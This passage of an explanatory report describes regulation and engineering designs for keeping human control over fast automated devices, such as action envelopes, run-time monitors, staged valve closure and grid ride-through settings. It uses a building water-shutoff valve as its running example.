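Article 14's reference to a stop button suggests that it requires live control. Baum and colleagues argue that their advance approach is compatible with the article because setting an agent's instructions, inspecting its record and revising the instructions are all part of using it. They also keep live intervention for conditions that the instructions specify. Their argument is reasonable for an agent that works for weeks, but less convincing for a device whose only important action is over in two seconds, because a stop button would do nothing during that action. Courts haven't had a chance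 to settle the question because the duties haven't started.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means that have legal effects or affect them to a similar degree. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision, so a human may review it only after it has been made. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, the review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

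Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't cover the clinic's loss of water, because data about a wet floor isn't personal data. It could apply if a smart lock shut a tenant out of her home because software judged her behaviour suspicious.

The Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, is the most specific about physical action. If a machine's behaviour can evolve as it learns, its control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. Machines generally need an emergency stop, except where one wouldn't reduce the risk, for instance because it wouldn't shorten the stopping time. A stop button may be useless on a machine that finishes moving before anyone can press it, but the manufacturer still has to make the machine safe in other ways.

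In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance for operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. The guidance recommends human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms, and leaves responsibility for safety with people. It also advises that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these systems. Operators can follow the guidance and still use a conventional automatic shutoff that acts in milliseconds.

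The clinic would gain little from any of these texts. They place duties mainly on manufacturers and operators, and the GDPR's right to human intervention applies only to decisions based on personal data. To get a say in when the valve may close, or a warning before someone changes the rule, the clinic would probably have to negotiate those terms in its lease.

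## Designs that keep people in control of fast devices

A lease clause requiring the water to stay on during the clinic's opening hours would achieve little if the valve still closed whenever its sensor got wet, so the building's equipment would have to change too. Nobody can judge a leak in the two to seven seconds the valve takes to close, so the useful changes limit what the valve may do in those seconds, give people more time, or make a mistake easier to undo.

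### Action envelopes

An action envelope is the set of actions and limits within which a device may act without human approval. Ghanem (2026) proposes such envelopes in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* for software that defends computer networks, where some responses can't wait for approval. A named, accountable person sets the limits beforehand. The software acts at its own speed within those limits, and people check a sample of its actions later. It must wait for approval before taking any action outside the limits, and may not take that action if there isn't time to wait.

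Ghanem's main test for letting software take an action without approval is whether the organisation can reverse it within a time it can tolerate. For example, software may block a suspicious internet address if the block expires automatically. It may disconnect a whole server only if there is a tested, automatic way to restore it.

An envelope for the leak valve could have these limits:

| Limit | Example | Failure it addresses |
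|---|---|---|
| Type | The software may close the valve but not open it | A stolen login or faulty rule restarts a flood |
| Size | One wet sensor can reduce the flow but not stop it | A small spill cuts off every tenant |
| Rate | One automatic closure a day | A faulty sensor closes the valve again after each reset |
| Duration | Reduced flow lasts ten minutes, then the valve closes or a person cancels | A restriction continues because nobody noticed it |

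The duration limit has to work differently for a valve than for a network block. When a block on an internet address expires, a customer who was wrongly blocked regains access. If a closed valve reopened by itself after an hour, a broken pipe would start leaking again.

Reversibility is also harder to judge for physical devices. The valve can reopen in seconds, but a nurse can't always resume a procedure she had to abandon. The time needed to reverse a closure also includes the hours before anyone notices it. Ghanem's test depends on what the organisation can tolerate, and for this valve the organisation is the building's owner, who might easily tolerate the clinic losing a morning.

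Ghanem's detailed rules are looser than the test because they also allow a fast action that nobody can reverse, if something independent of the software can verify it. Physical devices need this exception. For example, nobody can undo a car's emergency stop, but asking the driver first would usually be worse than stopping without asking.

An envelope will sometimes keep the device from acting when it should. The limits also need maintenance, and Ghanem would let only people change them, with a record of who made each change. This matters most for AI agents, since limits that an agent can widen by itself give little protection. Ghanem presents his central claims as hypotheses that still need testing.

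### Checking a command before it reaches the actuator

A constraint check enforces limits by comparing each command with the current state of the building and blocking it if the result would break a rule. *Modeling Actuation Constraints for IoT Applications* (Balaji, Campbell and colleagues, 2017) shows how many rules even a simple device can need. Its example home heating system controls only a heater and a fan, but it must keep the temperature, humidity and air quality comfortable, stay within the equipment's capacity, and use less power when the electricity company asks. Developers usually write such limits into each app separately. Balaji and colleagues want the platform to enforce them for every app, much as a computer's operating system stops one program from overwriting another's memory.

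Because the check depends on the current state, it can allow a command at one time and block it at another. Closing the building's main valve may be fine at midnight but dangerous while the sprinklers are running. Google's ban on agents unlocking doors is simpler because it applies whatever is happening in the house.

People who can set constraints may have more power than those who can operate the device, because a constraint affects every later command. Balaji and colleagues suggest controlling the right to set constraints separately. For example, a health app might set safety limits, and a manufacturer's app might set the limits of its equipment. The clinic could likewise be allowed to set one constraint, "no full closure during opening hours", without being able to operate the valve. This would back up its lease clause with a technical limit. Someone would still have to decide what happens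 when the clinic's constraint conflicts with the owner's wish to prevent a flood.

Balaji and colleagues propose keeping the rules in the cloud, where people can update them in one place, but enforcing them in the building when a delay would matter. Their short paper does not test this arrangement.

A check can also be out of date by the time the command takes effect. This caused a long outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, on 19 and 20 October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one program regularly wrote plans for directing traffic to a database service, and three copies of a second program put the plans into effect. Before starting, each copy checked once that its plan was newer than the one in use. The failure then took four steps:

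1. One copy passed the check but ran into unusual delays.
2. Another copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The delayed copy overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now in use, and with it every address for the service.

The automation couldn't repair the damage, so engineers had to do it by hand. They restored the addresses after about two and a half hours, but other services took much longer to recover. A second check just before the overwrite could have caught the error. The leak valve's controller could similarly reject any command based on a sensor reading more than a few seconds old.

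Later in the same outage, automatic health checks wrongly removed working equipment from service. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m., almost three hours later. AWS afterwards said it was adding a limit on how much capacity the automation could remove in such cases. This is the kind of size limit an action envelope contains, and it restricts removals without waiting for an engineer to step in.

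### A monitor that takes over at the last safe moment

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how his instructor, watching from another aircraft, told him three times over the radio to recover. At about the third call, an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had recognised the danger in time but could not control the student's aircraft.

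The F-16's system is an example of run-time assurance, in which an automatic monitor replaces or alters the main controller's commands when they would make the system unsafe. The monitor doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so that controller can be a person, an AI model or any other software. Engineers can concentrate on verifying a simple monitor and backup, and don't have to repeat that work each time the main controller changes.

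The Simplex architecture switches between a complex controller and a simpler one that engineers trust. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with a second steering wheel and set of brakes.

The monitor has to switch before anything has gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit the wall, but no controller can save it. If the car's speed is *v*, its strongest braking is *b* and its distance from the wall is *d*, it can still stop only if

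*v*² / 2*b* < *d*

At 100 miles an hour (44.7 metres a second), with braking of 8 metres per second every second, it needs 125 metres. If the monitor and brakes take a time *τ* to respond, the condition becomes

*vτ* + *v*² / 2*b* < *d*

Half a second of delay adds another 22 metres, or more if the car is still accelerating.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives a general form of the switching test. The monitor works out what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the trusted controller took over after that. If the system would stay safe, the complex controller continues. If not, the monitor switches immediately. A common shortcut, described in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is to switch a little before the edge of the safe region, at a margin based on

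fastest possible change × length of the interval

For a slow actuator, the margin also has to cover the time it takes to move.

The same calculation can give the building manager more time. Suppose water in the basement drains into a pit with an area of 0.4 square metres, which overflows when the water is 300 millimetres (mm) deep. The worst likely burst, at 100 litres a minute, would raise the level by 250 mm a minute. The slower of the two valves takes 6.6 seconds to respond and close, and the level would rise by about 28 mm in that time. If the monitor triggers the valve at 270 mm, the pit won't overflow.

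| What happens | Time until the monitor closes the valve |
|---|---|
| A cleaner spills 10 litres | Never, because the level rises only 25 mm |
| A pipe leaks 20 litres a minute | 5.4 minutes |
| A pipe bursts at 100 litres a minute | 65 seconds |

The manager needs two minutes to find out what happened, so she could deal with the ordinary leak herself. If she is asleep, or if the pipe bursts, the monitor closes the valve without her. This design gives her most of the time the pit provides, unlike a rule that closes the valve as soon as the floor is wet.

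Run-time assurance can be too cautious, because the full safe region is often hard to calculate. Engineers use a smaller region instead, so the monitor sometimes intervenes unnecessarily. They can calculate the region beforehand or have the monitor simulate the backup manoeuvre while the device is operating. Simulation copes better with changing surroundings, but it needs more computing power, and its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a trade-off between computing power and caution in current methods of deriving the rule for switching to the backup.

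The monitor also needs a rule for giving control back. If it gave control back as soon as the danger passed, control might keep switching between the two controllers. The design in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore keeps the trusted controller in charge for a minimum time so that the system can settle. The leak valve's manual reset is stricter, because a person must decide that the danger is over.

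The method's guarantee holds only if the monitor and backup work correctly and the model of the system is accurate. If the level sensor in the pit got stuck at 100 mm, the monitor would never close the valve. The F-16 rescue shows that the method can work when no person can act, but we can't tell from one rescue how often such systems fail or intervene needlessly.

It also needs a safe state, a condition that the system can enter and hold at acceptable risk without further human action. A ground vehicle can usually stop somewhere safe, and an aeroplane can circle. The leak valve has no obvious safe state while the clinic depends on the same pipe, because leaving it open may flood the basement and closing it cuts off the clinic's water.

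### Staged movement and veto periods

Staged movement splits one large action into smaller steps. The valve could cut the flow to a quarter, wait ten minutes, and then close completely. If the first step also cut a leak of 20 litres a minute to a quarter, about 50 litres would escape during the wait instead of 200. In a false alarm, the tenants would still have a weak flow of water during the wait.

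Cutting the water flow to a quarter instead of shutting it off requires a motorised valve that can stop partway, since an ordinary solenoid valve is either open or closed. The installer would also have to measure the flow, because a valve turned three-quarters closed may let through much more or less than a quarter of the water. A bad leak could take most of the reduced flow, leaving the tenants with a trickle.

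The ten minutes serve as a veto period, which helps only if someone who can cancel the action knows about it and waiting is reasonably safe. In the previous section's invented example, the manager caught so few false closures at night that vetoes saved an average of only €50 per wet reading, while waiting cost €550. If partial closure reduced the water damage during the wait from €500 to €125, the cost of waiting would fall to about €360. But partial closure doesn't alert the manager, so vetoes would still save only €50, and the valve should still close at once at night.

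After sending the alert, the controller could start the ten-minute wait only if someone tapped "I'm checking" within 30 seconds. Otherwise, it would close the valve, much as an automated lane-keeping system stops the car when the driver doesn't respond. This would avoid the worst kind of delay, in which the basement floods while the alert goes unread. But it would also give the manager a reason to tap the button before she was ready to check, so someone should test how people use it.

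### Many devices on one grid

None of these measures prevents thousands of devices from acting correctly at the same moment. Designers can stagger the reactions by giving the devices different thresholds. Suppose solar panels producing 3,000 megawatts (MW) are set to disconnect when the grid's frequency gets too high, and a fault leaves a surplus of 600 MW. If every panel has the same threshold, they all disconnect and the surplus becomes a shortage of 2,400 MW. If the thresholds differ, the panels disconnect a few at a time, which lowers the frequency, and the process can stop after about 600 MW has disconnected.

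Spreading out thresholds works only when each disconnection relieves the condition that caused it. In the Spanish blackout, each power plant that disconnected because of high voltage raised the voltage for the rest. Different thresholds might have slowed that chain reaction, but they wouldn't have stopped it. In such cases devices need to stay connected through brief disturbances, an ability engineers call ride-through, and help correct the voltage if they can.

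The main US standard for this is IEEE 1547, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. It covers solar panels, batteries and other small sources connected to local power networks. In a 2023 guideline, NERC lists the standard's default settings for low voltage, which vary between three categories of equipment:

| Category | Must disconnect after a deep dip | Must disconnect after a shallower dip |
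|---|---|---|
| I | Below 45% of normal voltage for 0.16 s | Below 70% for 2 s |
| II | Below 45% for 0.16 s | Below 70% for 10 s |
| III | Below 50% for 2 s | Below 88% for 21 s |

The voltage dips that made the data centres disconnect in July 2024 went as low as 25% of normal but lasted at most 0.066 seconds. The standard doesn't apply to data centres, but it shows how settings can change a device's response to such a dip. With the default settings, Category I and II equipment wouldn't have to disconnect, but it might not have to stay connected either, because the standard allows an exemption just before the disconnection time. Category III equipment would have to stay connected, though it would briefly stop supplying current.

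NERC advises regulators to avoid Category I, citing a study of the western North American grid in which devices in that category accounted for much of the disconnection during faults. But keeping devices connected longer during disturbances may increase the danger to repair crews that Germany's 50.2 Hz rule was meant to prevent. Many engineers who protect local networks thought the original Category III times were too long, and a 2020 amendment let utilities choose shorter ones.

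The standard also governs how equipment returns to service. According to *Clause-by-Clause Summary of Requirements in IEEE Standard 1547-2018* (Narang, Ingram and colleagues, 2020), voltage and frequency must first be within set ranges, and the equipment can add only a limited amount of power in a single step. Designers can also make each device wait for a random time before it returns. If the wait is up to ten minutes, owners lose five minutes of use on average, but the devices in a district don't all switch on at once.

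People keep some control over these automatic reactions. Utilities can change the settings within fixed ranges, and Narang and colleagues note that technicians must be able to adjust them after installation. Utilities may also require remote adjustment, which would have spared Germany many visits by electricians. Operators can limit a unit's output or withdraw its permission to run, at a control panel or over a communications link. Slides from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) give two seconds for withdrawing permission.

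NERC urges regulators to choose the settings early, because the effects of a bad choice grow with every installation and can be expensive to correct. IEEE (2026) still lists the 2018 edition with its 2020 amendment as the current standard. Small sources in most of Texas had reached 7,230 MW by the end of 2025, according to Texas RE's *DERs in the ERCOT Interconnection*, and ride-through remains a concern there.

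A random delay before a leak valve closes would only let out more water, so the manufacturer can stagger its updates instead. If it has 100,000 valves in use and sends each update to 1,000 of them first, an update that made the sensors too sensitive would close at most 1,000 valves. The other owners would get useful fixes a few days late.

### Records, reversal and repeated actions

Once a device has acted, people need to find out what it did and undo it if necessary. A useful record for the leak valve would contain:

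- the sensor readings and the time of each;
- the version of the rule that the controller applied, and who last changed it;
- when the controller sent each command, and when the valve moved;
- when the alert reached someone's phone;
- the last moment at which a cancel command would have worked.

The last entry would help protect the manager from blame for a closure she had no realistic chance to stop. The clocks also have to agree, which they didn't at some sites in the Spanish blackout. Good records take up storage and reduce privacy somewhat, because a building's water use shows when people are at home.

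People must be able to reverse a device's action even when it has left things in an unusual state. In the AWS outage, the clean-up program had deleted the plan in use, and the automation could no longer apply any new plan. The leak valve would have a similar weakness if its reset button worked only through the app. The manager could test this by closing the valve on a quiet Sunday and timing how long the caretaker takes to get the water running again. She also needs that figure to decide whether a closure can be reversed quickly enough.

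Before closing a valve a second time, the controller should take into account whether anyone has checked the pipe since the first closure. If the caretaker has just found the pipe dry and reopened the valve, another wet reading probably means a damp floor or a faulty sensor, so the controller should reduce the flow and wait for him. If nobody has checked, a repeated wet reading makes a real leak more likely, so the valve should close.

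Waiting for a person also causes problems when many devices do it at once, as in 2024, when people reconnected the data centres slowly by hand.

### When the connection fails

The AWS outage also affected Eight Sleep's beds and mattress covers, which heat or cool the sleeper, can raise the head of the bed, and relied on AWS at the time. *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds*, published by 404 Media, reported that some customers were stuck with the heat turned up, while others couldn't lower their beds from a sitting position. One woman unplugged hers from the wall, a crude manual control that needed no server. Unplugging would stop the heat, though it presumably wouldn't lower a raised bed.

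The company's chief executive, Matteo Franceschetti, apologised the same day and promised to make the beds "outage-proof". A co-founder said the company began sending out an "outage mode" the next day (BNN Bloomberg, *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash*, 2025).

Eight Sleep's *Making the Pod outage-proof* explains how this mode, now called Backup Mode, works. The app connects directly to the bed over Bluetooth. During an outage, the owner can turn the bed on or off, change the temperature, lower the base and stop an alarm. The bed stores its data and sends it to the company later. The bed stops adjusting itself through the night, because that depends on sleep analysis in the cloud. It also won't turn itself on at bedtime, and the owner can't set new alarms.

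The fallback, Backup Mode, is only partly automatic, although Eight Sleep describes it as automatic. The bed switches to it by itself after losing its Wi-Fi connection for five minutes. If the company's cloud service fails, as it did in October 2025, Eight Sleep's incident team has to enable the mode for the affected beds. A customer who wakes up too hot at night during such a failure therefore depends on someone at the company having noticed and acted. She also needs a working phone. A physical "off" button on the bed would remove both requirements.

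The company describes what the mode should do but doesn't report how it has performed in a real outage. Still, its choice of functions is sensible, because the controls that stop heat, noise and movement keep working while more complicated automation pauses.

A safe default would protect someone who stays asleep. The bed could have a watchdog, a timer that restarts whenever the device receives a signal from its controller. If the timer ran out, the heat would fall to a mild level or switch off. Choosing a default for the leak valve is harder. A valve that closes when the power fails protects the basement but cuts off the clinic's water in every power cut. A valve that stays in position keeps the clinic supplied but leaves the basement unprotected. A battery-powered controller in the basement would keep the valve working during short outages, and a hand-operated lever would work in long ones.

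### The clinic's building, redesigned

The most useful change to the building is probably to branch the clinic's supply off before the automatic valve, so that the valve can close at any hour without cutting off the clinic's water. Closing the valve is then close to a safe state for the rest of the building, since most tenants can manage without water until morning. The clinic gets its own sensor and shutoff valve, which its staff control during opening hours. The new branch may cost more than all the electronics, and a leak in the clinic's pipe needs a separate response, but the clinic no longer depends on somebody else answering an alert.

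The sprinklers also need a supply that the automatic valve can't cut off. For the other tenants, the daytime sequence would be:

1. The floor sensor gets wet. A buzzer sounds in the basement, the manager and caretaker receive an alert, and the main valve cuts the flow to a quarter.
2. If somebody confirms within 30 seconds that they are checking, the controller waits up to ten minutes. If nobody does, it closes the valve.
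3. A second sensor measures the level in the drainage pit. If the water reaches 270 mm, the valve closes at once, even during the wait.
4. A button beside the valve cancels a false alarm and restores the flow, but it can't override the pit sensor. A hand lever can, for use when the electronics fail.

At night the valve closes fully as soon as the floor sensor gets wet, because nobody is likely to use a veto period. All the rules run on a controller in the basement, so they work without an internet connection.

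The second sensor measures the depth of water in the pit because two similar sensors on the floor might make the same mistake. Ghanem uses a formula of this kind for software and the tools that check it. If two sensors give false readings with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that both do so together is

*p*₁*p*₂ + covariance

where the covariance measures how far their errors coincide. If each floor sensor gives a false reading on 1% of days and their errors are independent, both do so on 0.01% of days. If a cleaner's mop causes half of each sensor's false readings by wetting both at once, the figure is about 0.5%, or 50 times as high. A spilled bucket hardly changes the level in the pit.

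In this design, the floor sensor can close the valve on its own, and the pit sensor only speeds up full closure. If the system required both sensors before doing anything, one broken sensor could keep it from responding to a real leak.

The following estimates assume that a caretaker confirms he is checking but does nothing in a real leak, and that partial closure cuts any leak to a quarter:

| Daytime event | Original design | Redesign |
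|---|---|---|
| A cleaner spills a bucket | Every tenant loses water until someone resets the valve | Other tenants have weaker taps until the caretaker cancels; the clinic is unaffected |
| A pipe leaks 20 litres a minute | About 2 litres escape; every tenant loses water | About 50 litres collect in the pit; the valve closes after ten minutes |
| A pipe bursts at 100 litres a minute | About 11 litres escape; every tenant loses water | About 110 litres collect in the pit; the valve closes after about four minutes |

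The redesign lets out more water in a real leak, and it relies on the pit being empty and its drain clear. In a basement with electrical equipment on the floor and no pit, the valve would need to close sooner, even if that inconvenienced the tenants. The numbers also need testing in the actual building, because nobody can calculate in advance how quickly the caretaker will answer his phone.

For other devices, the choice of measures depends mainly on how long people have to intervene and whether they can reverse the action before it does serious harm:

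| Intervention window | Reversible in a tolerable time | Not reversible in a tolerable time |
|---|---|---|
| Longer than people reliably need | Veto period with a confirmed alert; records and easy reversal | Approval beforehand, with a safe default if nobody answers |
| Too short for people, but long enough for an automatic monitor | Action envelope with limits on size, rate and duration; later review | Run-time monitor with a trusted backup; staged movement; constraint check just before the action |
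| Too short even for a monitor | Tested automatic reversal; local manual control | Physical limits on force or flow; separate supply for people who would suffer most; otherwise no automatic action |
| Many devices reacting together | Random delays and gradual return; updates to a few devices first | Ride-through; staggered thresholds where each reaction relieves the cause |
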